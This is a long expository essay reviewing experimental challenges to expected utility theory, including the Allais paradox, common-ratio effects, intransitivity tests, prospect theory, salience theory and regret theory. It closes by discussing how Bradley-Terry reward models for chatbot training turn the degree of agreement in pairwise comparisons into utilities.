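Kahneman and Tversky attributed the pattern to the special appeal of certainty. Stecher and his co-authors (2020) propose instead that people are averse to receiving nothing, which is possible in every option except the sure 2,400. Their laboratory experiments supported this "zero effect" and found little or no evidence that certainty itself matters. Since a low u(0) can't produce the pattern, the aversion would have to depend on the rest of the lottery. Other economists think the pattern depends on which payoffs stand out in each comparison.

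### The common-ratio effect

Kahneman and Tversky also tested independence by scaling down the chances of winning. Of 95 people, 80% preferred 3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000. When the researchers divided both probabilities by four, 65% of the same people preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000.

Anyone who makes both choices violates independence in the same way as Gustafsson's ticket holder. If u(0) is 0, the first choice implies that u(3,000) is more than 0.8u(4,000), and the second implies that it is less. Economists call this switch the common-ratio effect because the two chances of winning have the same ratio in both pairs.

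### Cycles that may not be cycles

In 1969 Tversky tried to find people with intransitive preferences. He used five gambles, from a 7/24 chance of $5 to an 11/24 chance of $4, with each step cutting the prize by 25 cents and raising the chance of winning by 1/24. He showed the chances as shaded parts of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to pay. Someone might then choose between neighbours by prize, preferring $5 to $4.75, $4.75 to $4.50 and so on down to $4. But the difference in chance between the first and last gambles is easy to see, so she might choose between those two by chance and prefer the $4 gamble, which would make her preferences cyclic.

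Tversky tested 18 students in a preliminary session and selected eight who seemed prone to this. He then showed each of them all ten possible pairs of gambles 20 times. People often choose differently when they see the same pair again, so he counted a student as preferring one gamble to another if she chose it more than half the time. By this measure, several of the eight students had preferences that formed the cycle he had predicted.

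*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) argues that this measure can find cycles in people whose preferences are always transitive. In its example, a student regularly offers his adviser a choice between two of three meeting places: the alumni centre (A), the business library (B) and the coffee shop (C). She picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. She always picks the place closest to where she has just taught, which is next to A on Mondays, next to B on Wednesdays and across the street from C on Fridays. Her rankings on those days are ABC, BCA and CAB. Each ranking is transitive, and the cycle appears only when her choices from all three days are combined.

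Regenwetter and his colleagues propose a different test. If someone's ranking varies but is transitive every time, her choices should satisfy

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

for any three options, where P is how often she makes each choice. To see why, suppose that another student's adviser picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. Both preferences must hold together at least 80% of the time, and whenever they do, she must also prefer A to C.

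| | Jim's adviser | The other adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Picks A over B | 2/3 | 90% |
| Picks B over C | 2/3 | 90% |
| Picks A over C | 1/3 | 70% |
| Transitive by Tversky's measure? | No | Yes |
| Left side of the inequality | 1 | 1.1 |
| Could her ranking always be transitive? | Yes | No |

When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's data and to more than 20 other studies of people and animals, violations were about as common as chance alone would produce. Later attempts to repeat Tversky's experiment also failed to find his intransitive pattern, according to *Risky decision making*.

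Passing the test doesn't prove that a person never has cyclic preferences. Someone might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A on one day in three, and rank the three options at random on the other days. She would then pick A over B 2/3 of the time (1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3), and likewise B over C and C over A, which are the same figures as for Jim's adviser. Still, the evidence that people break transitivity is much weaker than the evidence that they break independence.

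The defence of transitivity also allows a person's ranking to change from one occasion to the next. Jim's adviser changes her rankings but always aims to walk as little as possible, so a utility function over walking distances would explain all her choices. The woman who wants to go to the gym only when she thinks about her resolution might also satisfy transitivity, because she has a transitive ranking at each moment, but that wouldn't show that she has a stable aim behind those rankings.

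### One option, two answers

The theorem implicitly assumes that a person has one preference between two lotteries, which she reveals however we describe the lotteries or ask about them. Two sets of experiments cast doubt on this assumption.

In the early 1970s the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic studied choices between a likely small prize and an unlikely large one, such as an 8/9 chance of $4 and a 1/9 chance of $40. People often choose the likely prize but ask for more money to sell the long shot. Suppose a woman chooses the likely prize, but would sell it for as little as $3.50 and would sell the long shot for no less than $6. If those are her true minimum prices, she finds the long shot as good as $6, prefers $6 to $3.50, and finds $3.50 as good as the likely prize, even though she chose the likely prize over the long shot.

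The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that these preference reversals came from careless experiments, such as ones without real money. They ran their own experiments in 1979 to discredit the finding, but the reversals persisted. In 1990, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman traced most of the reversals to how people set prices, though a few may be the failures of transitivity they all resemble. People seem to start from the $40 when they name a price and don't reduce it enough for the long odds. The woman may therefore have one stable preference when she chooses and another when she sets a price, and expected utility theory has no rule for deciding which of the two is hers.

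Tversky and Kahneman (1981) changed only the wording of a choice. They asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% preferred to save 200 for certain. Another group chose between a programme under which 400 people would die and one with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group preferred the certain result, although it is the same as saving 200.

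Some participants may have read the options differently, for instance by taking "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. But if they understood both versions the same way, no set of utilities for numbers of survivors can explain why most people preferred the safe programme in one wording and the gamble in the other.

Daniel Ellsberg's paradox often appears alongside these results, but it is evidence against Savage's theory rather than von Neumann and Morgenstern's. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference suggests they consider black less likely than red, and the second suggests they consider it more likely. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem assumes that the chooser knows the probabilities,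 so it doesn't apply to the urn.

### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky (1979) also offered a theory of how people do choose, called prospect theory. It changes expected utility theory in two ways. First, people evaluate outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, rather than as final amounts of wealth, and a loss matters more to them than a gain of the same size. Second, people don't weight outcomes by their probabilities. In Tversky and Kahneman's (1992) revision of the theory, they give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to moderate and high ones.

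Reference points can explain the answers about the disease. Compared with everyone dying, saving 200 lives is a gain, and people tend to prefer a sure gain to a gamble. Compared with nobody dying, the same result is a loss of 400 lives, and people tend to gamble to avoid a sure loss.

The weights can explain the Allais paradox. In the 1992 version, the weight for a chance p of winning is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

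and the estimate of γ for a typical participant was 0.61. With that estimate, a 1% chance counts as about 5.5%, a 50% chance as 42% and a 99% chance as 91%. In Kahneman and Tversky's first pair, the gamble offers a 99% chance of winning at least 2,400. The missing 1% therefore costs it nearly 9 points of weight, and the slightly larger prize adds back only about 1. The gamble is worth about 0.92 times as much as the sure 2,400, so a person with these weights takes the sure thing. In the second pair the weights for 33% and 34% are almost the same, 0.334 and 0.339, so the larger prize decides and she takes the chance of 2,500.

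These weights work much like Buchak's function r, although prospect theory only describes how people actually choose. Like the ticket holder, a person who makes the Allais choices can assign a stable number to every prize, so the paradox alone doesn't show that her evaluations of the prizes are confused or changing.

Prospect theory also predicts that people will pay more than $1 for a 1% chance of winning $100 and more than $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $100. According to Data Colada, a blog about research methods, dozens and possibly hundreds of studies have replicated these patterns.

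### How often the patterns appear

In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020), Kai Ruggeri, Sonia Alí and a large team put the questions from the 1979 study to 4,098 people in 19 countries, changing only the currencies and amounts to suit each place. The results replicated for 94% of the questions, though some were weaker than in 1979. Kahneman and Tversky had based their theory on 13 contrasts between answers, and 12 of them replicated.

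So people still answer Kahneman and Tversky's questions much as they did in 1979. Other questions about the same axiom often get different answers. *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, 2022) collected 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the paradox a fragile finding. *How common is the common-ratio effect?* did the same for 143 versions of the common-ratio problem.

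| | Versions tested | Usual effect | No effect | Reverse effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allais paradox | 81 | 38 (47%) | 27 (33%) | 16 (20%) |
| Common-ratio effect | 143 | 85 (59%) | 43 (30%) | 15 (10%) |

The Allais paradox is likely to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical, the middle prize is close to the top one, and the experimenters list the probability of each prize instead of describing the lottery in stages. Kahneman and Tversky's version has all three features. Their participants imagined winning most of a month's family income, and the middle prize of 2,400 was close to the top prize of 2,500.

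Small real stakes seem to produce fewer violations, which gives some support to expected utility as an approximation. But the reverse effect, in which a person takes the risk in the first pair and plays safe in the second, also breaks independence. Experimenters found one effect or the other in about two-thirds of the Allais versions, so a utility function that fits choices in one set of problems may fail in another. These counts cover experiments that researchers chose to run, often in search of violations, so they don't show how often people break independence in daily life.

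### Errors that look like preferences

If people sometimes pick an option they don't prefer, their choices can break an axiom even when their preferences don't. In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual evidence for the common-ratio effect may come from such choices.

Dividing the chances of winning by four also divides the gap in expected utility between the two options by four, so errors of the same size will change more choices. In the model of errors where the odds of a choice depend only on the utility gap, dividing the gap by four reduces the odds to their fourth root. Under this model, someone who picks the sure 3,000 over the gamble with odds of 16 to 1 (94% of the time) will pick the 25% chance of 3,000 with odds of only 2 to 1 (67% of the time).

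Errors can even turn a majority into a minority. Suppose 70 of 100 people choose as she does. The other 30 like the riskier option so much that they almost never pick the sure 3,000, and they pick the 25% chance of 3,000 only one time in 21. Then about 66 people will take the safer option in the first pair and about 48 in the second, though nobody's preferences violate independence.

The same explanation doesn't work for Kahneman and Tversky's Allais problem, because the gap in expected utility is the same in both pairs of options. Even errors that differ between the pairs are unlikely to explain the choices. Suppose only that people's preferences obey independence and that everyone picks the option she prefers at least half the time. People who didn't prefer the sure 2,400 would then have taken it at most half the time, so for 82% to take it, at least 64% must have preferred it. By independence,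 that 64% also preferred the 34% chance of 2,400 in the second pair. At least half of them, or 32% of everyone, should have picked it, but only 17% did. With 72 participants, luck could explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

The corresponding figures for the common-ratio problem are compatible with error, but only if the errors were very large. If 80% took the sure 3,000, at least 60% preferred it, so at least 30% should have taken the 25% chance of 3,000, and 35% did.

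McGranaghan and colleagues therefore asked people for valuations instead of choices. For example, a participant might say what sure amount is as good as an 80% chance of $40, and then what prize, at a 25% chance, is as good as a 20% chance of $40. Under expected utility theory the two amounts should be the same, because each is the x that satisfies u(x) = 0.8u($40) when u(0) is 0. Errors spread the answers out but needn't push them in one direction. In an online experiment with 900 participants, the researchers found no evidence of a systematic common-ratio preference.

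Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) reply in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* that valuation tests are themselves biased and have little predictive power under standard expected-utility assumptions. A bias could arise if each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. An error that is symmetric in utility is then asymmetric in dollars, so larger errors can raise the average valuation. The reply somewhat weakens the null result, but it doesn't make the older experiments evidence that nearly everyone has a common-ratio preference.

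McGranaghan and her colleagues still don't think expected utility theory is right. In a later paper, *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (2026), they tested many more combinations of prizes and probabilities, and found regularities that fit none of the leading alternatives to expected utility. They propose a new model based on "upside potential". So prospect theory could also be wrong about independence, even though it describes many of the classic answers well.

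### The same patterns without any risk

People might also break the axioms because lotteries are hard to evaluate. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested this by removing the risk. He asked people to value lotteries, such as a 10% chance of $25, and what he calls deterministic mirrors, such as 10% of $25 for certain. The mirror involves no chance and is worth exactly $2.50, so someone who values it at $4 must have misjudged the amount and can't be expressing a taste for long shots.

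Oprea's participants made the same kinds of errors with mirrors as with lotteries, often to the same degree. With mirrors, they seemed to overweight small probabilities and to be averse to losses, even though there were no probabilities and they couldn't lose anything. Participants who misvalued mirrors the most also tended to depart most from expected value with lotteries. Oprea concludes that much of the behaviour behind prospect theory comes from mistakes about complicated options rather than preferences about risk.

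A reanalysis of his data, *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity Comment*, attributes the result to a confusing experiment. Three-quarters of the participants made errors on comprehension questions about the instructions, and the similarity between mirrors and lotteries came from this group, who would naturally value a mirror like a lottery if they mistook it for one. They also chose a plainly worse option 5 to 10 times as often as people in earlier studies.

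Oprea answers that the link between a person's errors on mirrors and her valuations of lotteries is about as strong among participants who made no errors in training. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that some of the same mental shortcuts affect both. It doesn't fully restore the more striking claim that people in general treat mirrors and lotteries alike, which depended much more on the confused participants.

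The dispute affects what we can infer about values from the violations. If a woman overpays for a 1% chance of $100 because she can't easily work out what it is worth, the price she pays is poor evidence of how much she cares about money or risk. She might still have a utility function that she applies badly.

### Do people want to obey the axioms?

One way to find out whether a violation is a mistake is to show it to the person who made it. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, did this with 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. They first explained six rules, using coloured circles to stand for unknown lotteries. The rules included transitivity, independence and a simple form of consistency, which requires someone who chooses one lottery over another to always do so. Participants could have a choice made for them according to a rule or make it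 themselves. For example, if a participant accepted transitivity and then chose A over B and B over C, the experimenters would choose A over C for them without asking.

About 85% of participants accepted each rule. To check that they weren't just agreeing with everything, the researchers also offered the opposite of each rule, such as one that would give the woman C over A. Only about 10% accepted these.

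Participants then made 33 choices between lotteries that the researchers had picked to produce violations. 75% of those who had accepted independence broke it at least once, as did 43% of those who had accepted transitivity. Even among those who had accepted consistency, 46% broke it. Overall, people who accepted a rule broke it about as often as people who hadn't.

Finally, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed participants each conflict between a rule and their choices, and let them drop the rule, change their choices or leave the conflict as it was. Across all six rules, participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, dropped the rule in 13% and left the conflict in 37%. The results were much less favourable to independence, both in the laboratory and in an online version with 500 people.

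| Rule and setting | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency, laboratory | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Transitivity, laboratory | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence, laboratory | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Opposite of independence, laboratory | 24% | 28% | 38% |
| Independence, online | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 31% | 22% | 41% |

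In the remaining cases, participants changed something but their choices still conflicted with the rule, or they changed both the choices and the rule.

Most people who break transitivity or choose inconsistently seem to regard it as a mistake once they see it. I don't think the same experiment shows this for independence. Online participants who had accepted the opposite of independence changed their choices to fit it just as often as others changed theirs to fit independence. Some may have deferred to whichever rule they were shown, or not understood it. Participants who did better on a test of careful thinking were about as likely to drop independence (30%) as to change their choices (27%), while those who did worse were twice as likely to change their choices as to drop the rule.

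Other studies of reconsidered choices disagree. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball gave 596 Cornell students hypothetical decisions about investing for retirement, then showed them where their answers conflicted with expected-utility axioms. After the students reconsidered, their answers fitted almost all of the axioms better. But Herweg, Hippel and colleagues found in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2024) that about 70% of the violations they could clearly interpret were intentional and the rest were mistakes. They could classify almost half of their participants. Of these, 24% maximised expected utility, another 24% made occasional mistakes, and 52% rejected the axioms as a standard for their choices.

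A later version of the study, *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), points out that such experiments involve some "education" or "preaching". A student who changes her answer after an explanation may have discovered what she wanted all along, or the explanation may have changed what she wants. Her original choices don't show which happened. But if she keeps her Allais choices after she has understood the conflict, a defender of utility functions can no longer call them a slip. The defender has to argue that she is wrong to want what she wants, and has to do so with money pumps or something like them, because she has already considered the axiom and rejected it.

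## When momentary signals add up to a utility function, and when they do not

People who keep their Allais choices after seeing the conflict have no VNM utility function over the prizes. It would be easy to blame their evaluative signals, which come and go in moments. But someone who always followed her signals could in principle satisfy all four axioms, even though a signal and a utility function are very different things:

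| | Evaluative signal | VNM utility function |
|---|---|---|
| What it applies to | A thing or plan, as the person sees it now | Outcomes, and through their averages every lottery over them |
| Stability | Can change with hunger, attention or learning | One set of numbers for every choice it covers |
| What the numbers mean | The sign marks good or bad, and the size marks how much | Only the relative sizes of the gaps matter |
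| Causal role | Helps to produce the choice | None required |

A utility function can summarise a person's choices without causing them, so it could summarise choices that her signals produce. Whether any utility function fits her choices depends on how her signals change with the probabilities of outcomes, and on whether an option produces the same signal whatever she compares it with.

### One number for each option

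Suppose that at six o'clock a woman assigns a valence of +2 to the thought of dinner with friends, +1 to a quiet night at home and −1 to the cinema. If she always prefers the option with the higher number, her preferences are complete, because any two numbers are either equal or one is higher. They are also transitive, because the order of numbers is transitive. This holds however her brain arrived at the numbers. Worley's model gives every perceived state such a number, so it gives her a complete and transitive ranking at each moment.

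A simple signal theory may describe people's preferences as more orderly than they are, because it does not allow preferential gaps like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. If each item had an exact number and a person always preferred the higher one, adding a dollar to the egg should break any tie. A defender could say that the signals are too coarse to register a dollar. In *Values, Valence, and Alignment*, Worley is unsure whether the complete ordering is a feature of his model or a bug.

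The ranking still gives only an ordinal utility. Even if her brain produces +2 for dinner and −1 for the cinema, it need not give a coin flip between them the average value of 0.5, because the thought of the coin flip has its own valence.

### When the signals average

To get a VNM utility function, we need the valence of a lottery to be exactly the average of the valences of its prizes, with their probabilities as weights. Write V for valence, and suppose that she compares a chance p of X with the same chance of Y, and gets Z otherwise in both cases. The difference in valence is

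[pV(X) + (1−p)V(Z)] − [pV(Y) + (1−p)V(Z)] = p[V(X) − V(Y)]

Z cancels out, so she prefers the first lottery exactly when she prefers X to Y, as the independence axiom requires. Continuity also follows from the averaging.

A reinforcement learner's value function averages in this way because it is an expectation. If the visit to the dentist is worth 6.2 and there is a 50% chance that the dentist cancels, leaving the learner with no reward, the appointment is worth 3.1. A learner that knew the exact value of each option and always chose the one with the highest value would satisfy all four axioms, with the discounted total of its rewards as its utility. Brains can only estimate such values, so people could at best come close to this.

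Steady signals can also violate independence. Buchak's ticket holder assigns one fixed number to every lottery, so her preferences are complete and transitive, but her numbers aren't probability-weighted averages because she gives extra weight to the worse result. For her preferences to be intransitive, an option's number would have to change depending on what she compares it with.

### A cycle made of attention

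The car buyer who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A shows how this can happen. Suppose she scores each car from 0 to 3 on three attributes:

| | Speed | Safety | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Car B | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Car C | 1 | 0 | 3 |

If she gives each attribute a fixed weight, every car has one total, so her preferences cannot form a cycle. With weights of 0.5 for speed, 0.4 for safety and 0.1 for beauty, the totals are 1.9, 1.3 and 0.8, so she prefers A to B to C. With equal weights, the cars tie.

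Now suppose she notices only the attribute on which two cars differ most. A and B differ most in speed, so she prefers A. B and C differ most in safety, so she prefers B. C and A differ most in beauty, so she prefers C. Her scores for the cars never changed, and each time she chose the car that seemed better. But car A counted as a 3 when she compared it with B and as a 0 against C, so no single number can represent its value to her.

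The shift in attention doesn't have to be this extreme. Suppose she gives the largest difference its full weight, multiplies the second largest by δ and the smallest by δ², where δ is between 0 and 1. A's advantage over B is then

3 − 2δ − δ²

which is positive for any δ below 1. The other two comparisons give the same sum, so the slightest tilt towards the largest difference creates a cycle. This is because the cars would otherwise tie. If A scored 3.2 for speed, the cycle would appear only with δ below about 0.95, and a car that was much better overall would win every comparison unless her attention shifted a great deal.

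### Salience theory

Three economists have turned this idea into a theory of choice under risk. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2012), in *Salience Theory of Choice Under Risk*, propose that people pay most attention to the possibilities in which their options pay very different amounts. The theory works with states of the world, each of which settles what both lotteries pay. If one lottery would pay x in a state and the other y, one formula they use for the salience of that state is

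σ(x, y) = |x − y| / (|x| + |y| + θ)

where θ is a small positive number. A state is more salient if the gap between the payoffs is wider, and less salient if both payoffs are large. With θ at 0.1, the salience of $10 against nothing is 0.99, and that of $110 against $100 is only 0.05.

The chooser ranks the states by salience. She leaves the probability of the most salient state unchanged, multiplies the probability of the next by δ, the one after by δ², and so on, then rescales the results to add up to 1. When δ = 1, she weighs states by their probabilities, as expected utility theory requires. When δ is below 1, Bordalo and colleagues call her a local thinker.

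This is salience in the unsigned sense, since a sharp difference between two losses stands out just as a sharp difference between two gains does. The prizes have fixed values, and salience only affects how much each one counts. On this theory, salience distorts how people act on values that come from somewhere else, so the theory is not a version of the thesis that values are salience signals.

### Deriving the Allais pattern

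Salience theory can produce the Allais pattern even if each extra pound is worth the same to the chooser as the one before. In Kahneman and Tversky's first pair, one option pays 2,400 for certain and the other is a gamble. There are three states:

| Probability | Gamble pays | Sure option pays | Salience rank | Probability × gamble's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 2,400 | 1 | −24 |
| 33% | 2,500 | 2,400 | 2 | +33 |
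| 66% | 2,400 | 2,400 | 3 | 0 |

She takes the sure 2,400 if −24 + 33δ is negative, that is, if δ is below 24/33, or about 0.73. The gamble has the higher average payoff, but the small chance of winning nothing gets most of her attention.

In the second pair she chooses between a 33% chance of 2,500 and a 34% chance of 2,400. Bordalo and colleagues assume that people imagine a separate draw for each lottery, which gives four states:

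| Probability | 33% option pays | 34% option pays | Salience rank | Probability × 33% option's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21.78% | 2,500 | 0 | 1 | +544.5 |
| 22.78% | 0 | 2,400 | 2 | −546.7 |
| 11.22% | 2,500 | 2,400 | 3 | +11.2 |
| 44.22% | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The sum 544.5 − 546.7δ + 11.2δ² is positive for every δ from 0 to 1, so she takes the chance of 2,500 whatever her δ. Anyone with δ below about 0.73 therefore makes both of the usual choices.

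Bordalo and colleagues find that a δ of about 0.7 suits their other experiments, and at that value the sure 2,400 comes out ahead by only 24 to 23.1. In the second pair, the top two states are almost equally salient (with θ at 0.1, they differ by less than two parts in a million), yet the theory discounts only one of them. Bordalo and colleagues acknowledge that states of similar salience can get very different weights. They use ranks for simplicity and say that their main results also hold in a smoother version.

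### Cycles and prices

An *Online Appendix* to the paper shows that local thinkers can also have cyclic preferences over lotteries. For example, someone with δ at 0.75 and θ at 2 prefers:

- a 75% chance of $10 to a 7.5% chance of $100, because of the better odds;
- a 7.5% chance of $100 to $8 for certain, because the $100 stands out against the $8;
- $8 for certain to a 75% chance of $10, because the risk of getting nothing stands out.

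No such cycle can arise among independent lotteries that all have the same two or three possible payoffs, because the states keep the same order of salience from one comparison to the next and only their probabilities change. The theory also predicts a definite choice when someone chooses from all the lotteries at once. But since convincing cycles are hard to find in people's actual choices, predicting them does little to support the theory.

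Salience theory has a more useful explanation of preference reversals, in which people choose a likely small prize but put a higher price on a long shot. Someone who prices the long shot by itself may be comparing it with having nothing, so its large prize stands out. If so, the reversal should disappear when people price both lotteries together. Bordalo and colleagues tested this with a 97% chance of $4 and a 31% chance of $16. Among people who chose the likely prize, the average prices for the likely prize and the long shot were $4.60 and $5.20 when they saw each lottery alone, but $4.30 and $4.10 when they saw both. This is what the theory predicts, though an average of $4.60 for a lottery that pays at most $4 suggests that some people misunderstood the task.

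### One draw or two

The theory's most distinctive prediction concerns how the lotteries relate to each other. Suppose that a single draw settles both options in an Allais problem:

| | 1% | 33% | 66% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier option | 0 | 2,500 | z |
| Safer option | 2,400 | 2,400 | z |

In the first pair z is 2,400, and in the second it is 0. In both, the two options pay the same in the last column, so a local thinker ignores that column and her choice can't depend on z. The Allais pattern should therefore disappear. Expected utility theory never allows the pattern, while the usual weights in prospect theory allow it equally with one draw or two, because each option's probabilities are the same in both cases.

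When Bordalo and colleagues showed people the single-draw version, 80% made the same choice for both values of z. When they spelled out the states for separate draws, 35% switched in the way the theory predicts. *The Role of Salience and Attention in Choice under Risk* (2016) similarly reports that people took fewer risks the more closely the payoffs of the two lotteries moved together.

In *Risk and Rationality*, Bruhin, Manai and Santos-Pinto (2021) gave people three versions of the Allais problem, each with a single draw for both options and with a separate draw for each. The Allais pattern appeared more than twice as often with separate draws, but it didn't disappear with a single draw, so salience couldn't be the whole explanation. They then sorted participants by the theory that best fitted their choices, which was prospect theory for 38%, salience theory for 34% and expected utility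 theory for 28%. In a separate set of choices, the salience group showed about one and a half times as many preference reversals as the other two groups. This is fairly strong support for the classification, because the researchers hadn't used those choices to sort people.

### An extra column

These experiments shared a flaw. Changing from one draw to two also changes how the choice looks on the page. With a single draw, the riskier option's top prize appears in one column. With separate draws, it appears in two, once beside the safer option's prize and once beside nothing. People may give more weight to a prize because they see it twice, an effect psychologists call event-splitting. If so, they will seem to respond to the draws when they are only responding to the layout.

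Loewenfeld and Zheng (2024), in *Salience or event-splitting?*, separated the two effects with 296 students in Beijing. For about half of them, the number of columns changed with the draws, as in the earlier studies. The others always saw five columns with the same probabilities, and only the pairing of the payoffs changed. This is how much more common the Allais pattern became with separate draws, after subtracting people who switched in the opposite direction:

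| Probabilities in the problem | Columns changed too | Columns stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| 33%, 66% and 1% | +46 points | +11 points |
| 25%, 70% and 5% | +24 points | −1 point |
| 30%, 60% and 10% | +28 points | −14 points |
| All three problems | +33 points | −1 point |

Salience theory correctly predicted the direction of the effect for the first problem, which uses Kahneman and Tversky's probabilities, but failed on the other two. On average, the draws made no difference when the layout stayed the same. The theory also failed in a second set of choices, between lotteries with the same average and spread.

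Loewenfeld and Zheng's *Uncovering Correlation Sensitivity in Decision Making Under Risk* (2025) is even less favourable to salience theory. Most participants didn't respond to the correlation between the lotteries, and the minority who did pushed the overall result in the opposite direction from the theory's prediction.

None of this supports the claim that people have a utility function. A student who changes her choice because a prize appears in two columns has no settled preference between the two lotteries, and her reason for switching is even more superficial than the reason in salience theory.

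The more general idea that attention influences risky choices has better support. In *Testing for salience effects in choices under risk*, Nielsen, Sebald and Sørensen (2021) asked people to divide money between a safe and a risky investment. They varied how large the contrast between payoffs appeared without changing what anyone would receive, and the investments changed as a smooth version of salience theory predicts.

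*Individual and contextual effects of attention in risky choice* used eye-tracking to separate each person's usual pattern of attention from how her attention departed from that pattern on particular trials. Both predicted what people chose. The usual pattern could reflect a person's goals, and it works like the fixed weights in the car example, so it needn't cause inconsistency. The departures, however, could make her preferences cycle. People may also look longer at an option because they are already leaning towards it, so we can't tell from these correlations how much attention influences choice.

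### Attention or regret

Another explanation of the same choices is regret theory, in which people care about what they would have received if they had chosen differently. Someone who turns down a sure 2,400 and wins nothing feels worse than someone who wins nothing after choosing between two gambles that were both unlikely to win. Loewenfeld and Zheng point out that in choices between two lotteries, the original regret theory is mathematically a special case of salience theory. So a person's choices might fit both theories, although salience theory describes a distortion of what she values, while regret theory treats avoiding regret as one of the things she values.

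One way to tell whether attention or regret explains the effect is to show people a third lottery that they can't choose. It could draw their attention to different payoffs, but they have no reason to regret missing a lottery they were never offered. According to Bruhin and colleagues, Frydman and Mormann found that such a decoy changed how people evaluated the other lotteries, which supports attention as the explanation for at least part of the effect.

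If a person does care about regret, her Allais choices may fit a utility function after all. Suppose again that each extra pound is worth the same to her, but that "nothing, after turning down a sure 2,400" is a different outcome from plain "nothing", with a utility of r. The gamble in the first pair is then worth

0.33 × 2,500 + 0.66 × 2,400 + 0.01r = 2,409 + 0.01r

and she prefers the sure 2,400 if r is below −900. In the second pair neither option is certain, so r plays no part, and she prefers the chance of 2,500 because 825 is more than 816. She makes both Allais choices and satisfies independence over these more detailed outcomes.

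This defence is reasonable because it leads to further predictions. If r is −1,000, she should want a prize of at least 2,778 before she gives up the sure 2,400 for a 90% chance of winning. Without the regret, 2,667 would be enough. An experimenter could check this, and could also test whether she feels less regret when somebody else chooses for her.

### Putting the context into the outcomes

The same move can make any choices count as consistent. Broome's answer to the car buyer's cycle allows "car A, chosen over B" and "car A, chosen over C" to be different outcomes. In *Values, Valence, and Alignment*, Worley favours a version he credits to Stuart Armstrong, another AI alignment writer, in which a state of the world depends on the history that led to it. Crisps after chocolate and crisps after crackers, for example, would be different states. Worley thinks this removes most of the difficulties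 with treating people's preferences as an ordering.

Someone who chooses from each pair of three cars can make one of eight patterns of choices. Six of these match a ranking of the cars, and the other two are cycles. With five cars there are ten pairs and 1,024 possible patterns, but only 120 match a ranking. If each outcome includes the alternative she turned down, every one of the 1,024 patterns fits some set of utilities, such as 1 for each outcome she chose and 0 for each one she rejected, so assuming she has a utility function no longer rules out any pattern.

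The theorem also requires her to rank the new outcomes against each other, including "car A, chosen over B" against "car B, chosen over C". She can never choose directly between those two, because they come from different pairs. Her utilities for them would need some basis other than her choices, which is awkward for anyone who introduced utility as a summary of choices.

So a defender of utility functions needs to say in advance which differences count as differences in the outcome. Regret is a plausible candidate, because people say they feel it and it should affect other choices too. Hardly anyone would say they care about the number of columns in a table, so that is not a plausible candidate.

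Salience theory faces a milder version of the same complaint. Bordalo and colleagues acknowledge that critics may call models of context-dependent choice unfalsifiable, because such models can justify too many patterns. They answer that their assumptions about contrast and diminishing sensitivity rule out many patterns, including an effect of z when a single draw settles both lotteries. The experiments in Beijing support their claim that the theory is testable, but not the theory itself, because Loewenfeld and Zheng found choices that it predicted incorrectly. A utility function whose outcomes include the whole context of each choice would have fitted any answers the students gave, so it couldn't have predicted any of them.

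## Modelling people's preferences without assuming a utility function

A company that trains a chatbot has to predict which answers people will like, so it can't use a model that would fit any choice. The standard methods instead assume that every answer or action has one fixed score, and that people's choices reflect that score with some random error.

### Scores from comparisons

To train a chatbot on human feedback, engineers show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They use these comparisons to train a reward model, which scores new answers. Most reward models rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

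P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A. If two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts that people will split evenly. It predicts that 73% will prefer the higher-scoring answer if the gap is 1, and 88% if the gap is 2. This is the same model of errors that turned the tea drinker's two odds of 9 to 1 into odds of 81 to 1.

The engineers then train the chatbot to give answers with a high expected score, which treats the scores as VNM utilities even though they come from a different kind of evidence. Suppose 99% of people prefer an answer without a spelling mistake, and 60% prefer an answer that mentions a drug's rare side effect. The gaps in score are 4.6 and 0.4. A chatbot maximising its expected score would leave out the side effect if that cut the risk of a spelling mistake by ten percentage points. Von Neumann and Morgenstern measured gaps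 by asking which gambles a person would accept. Here the gaps measure how widely people agree, and people can agree almost unanimously about something trivial.

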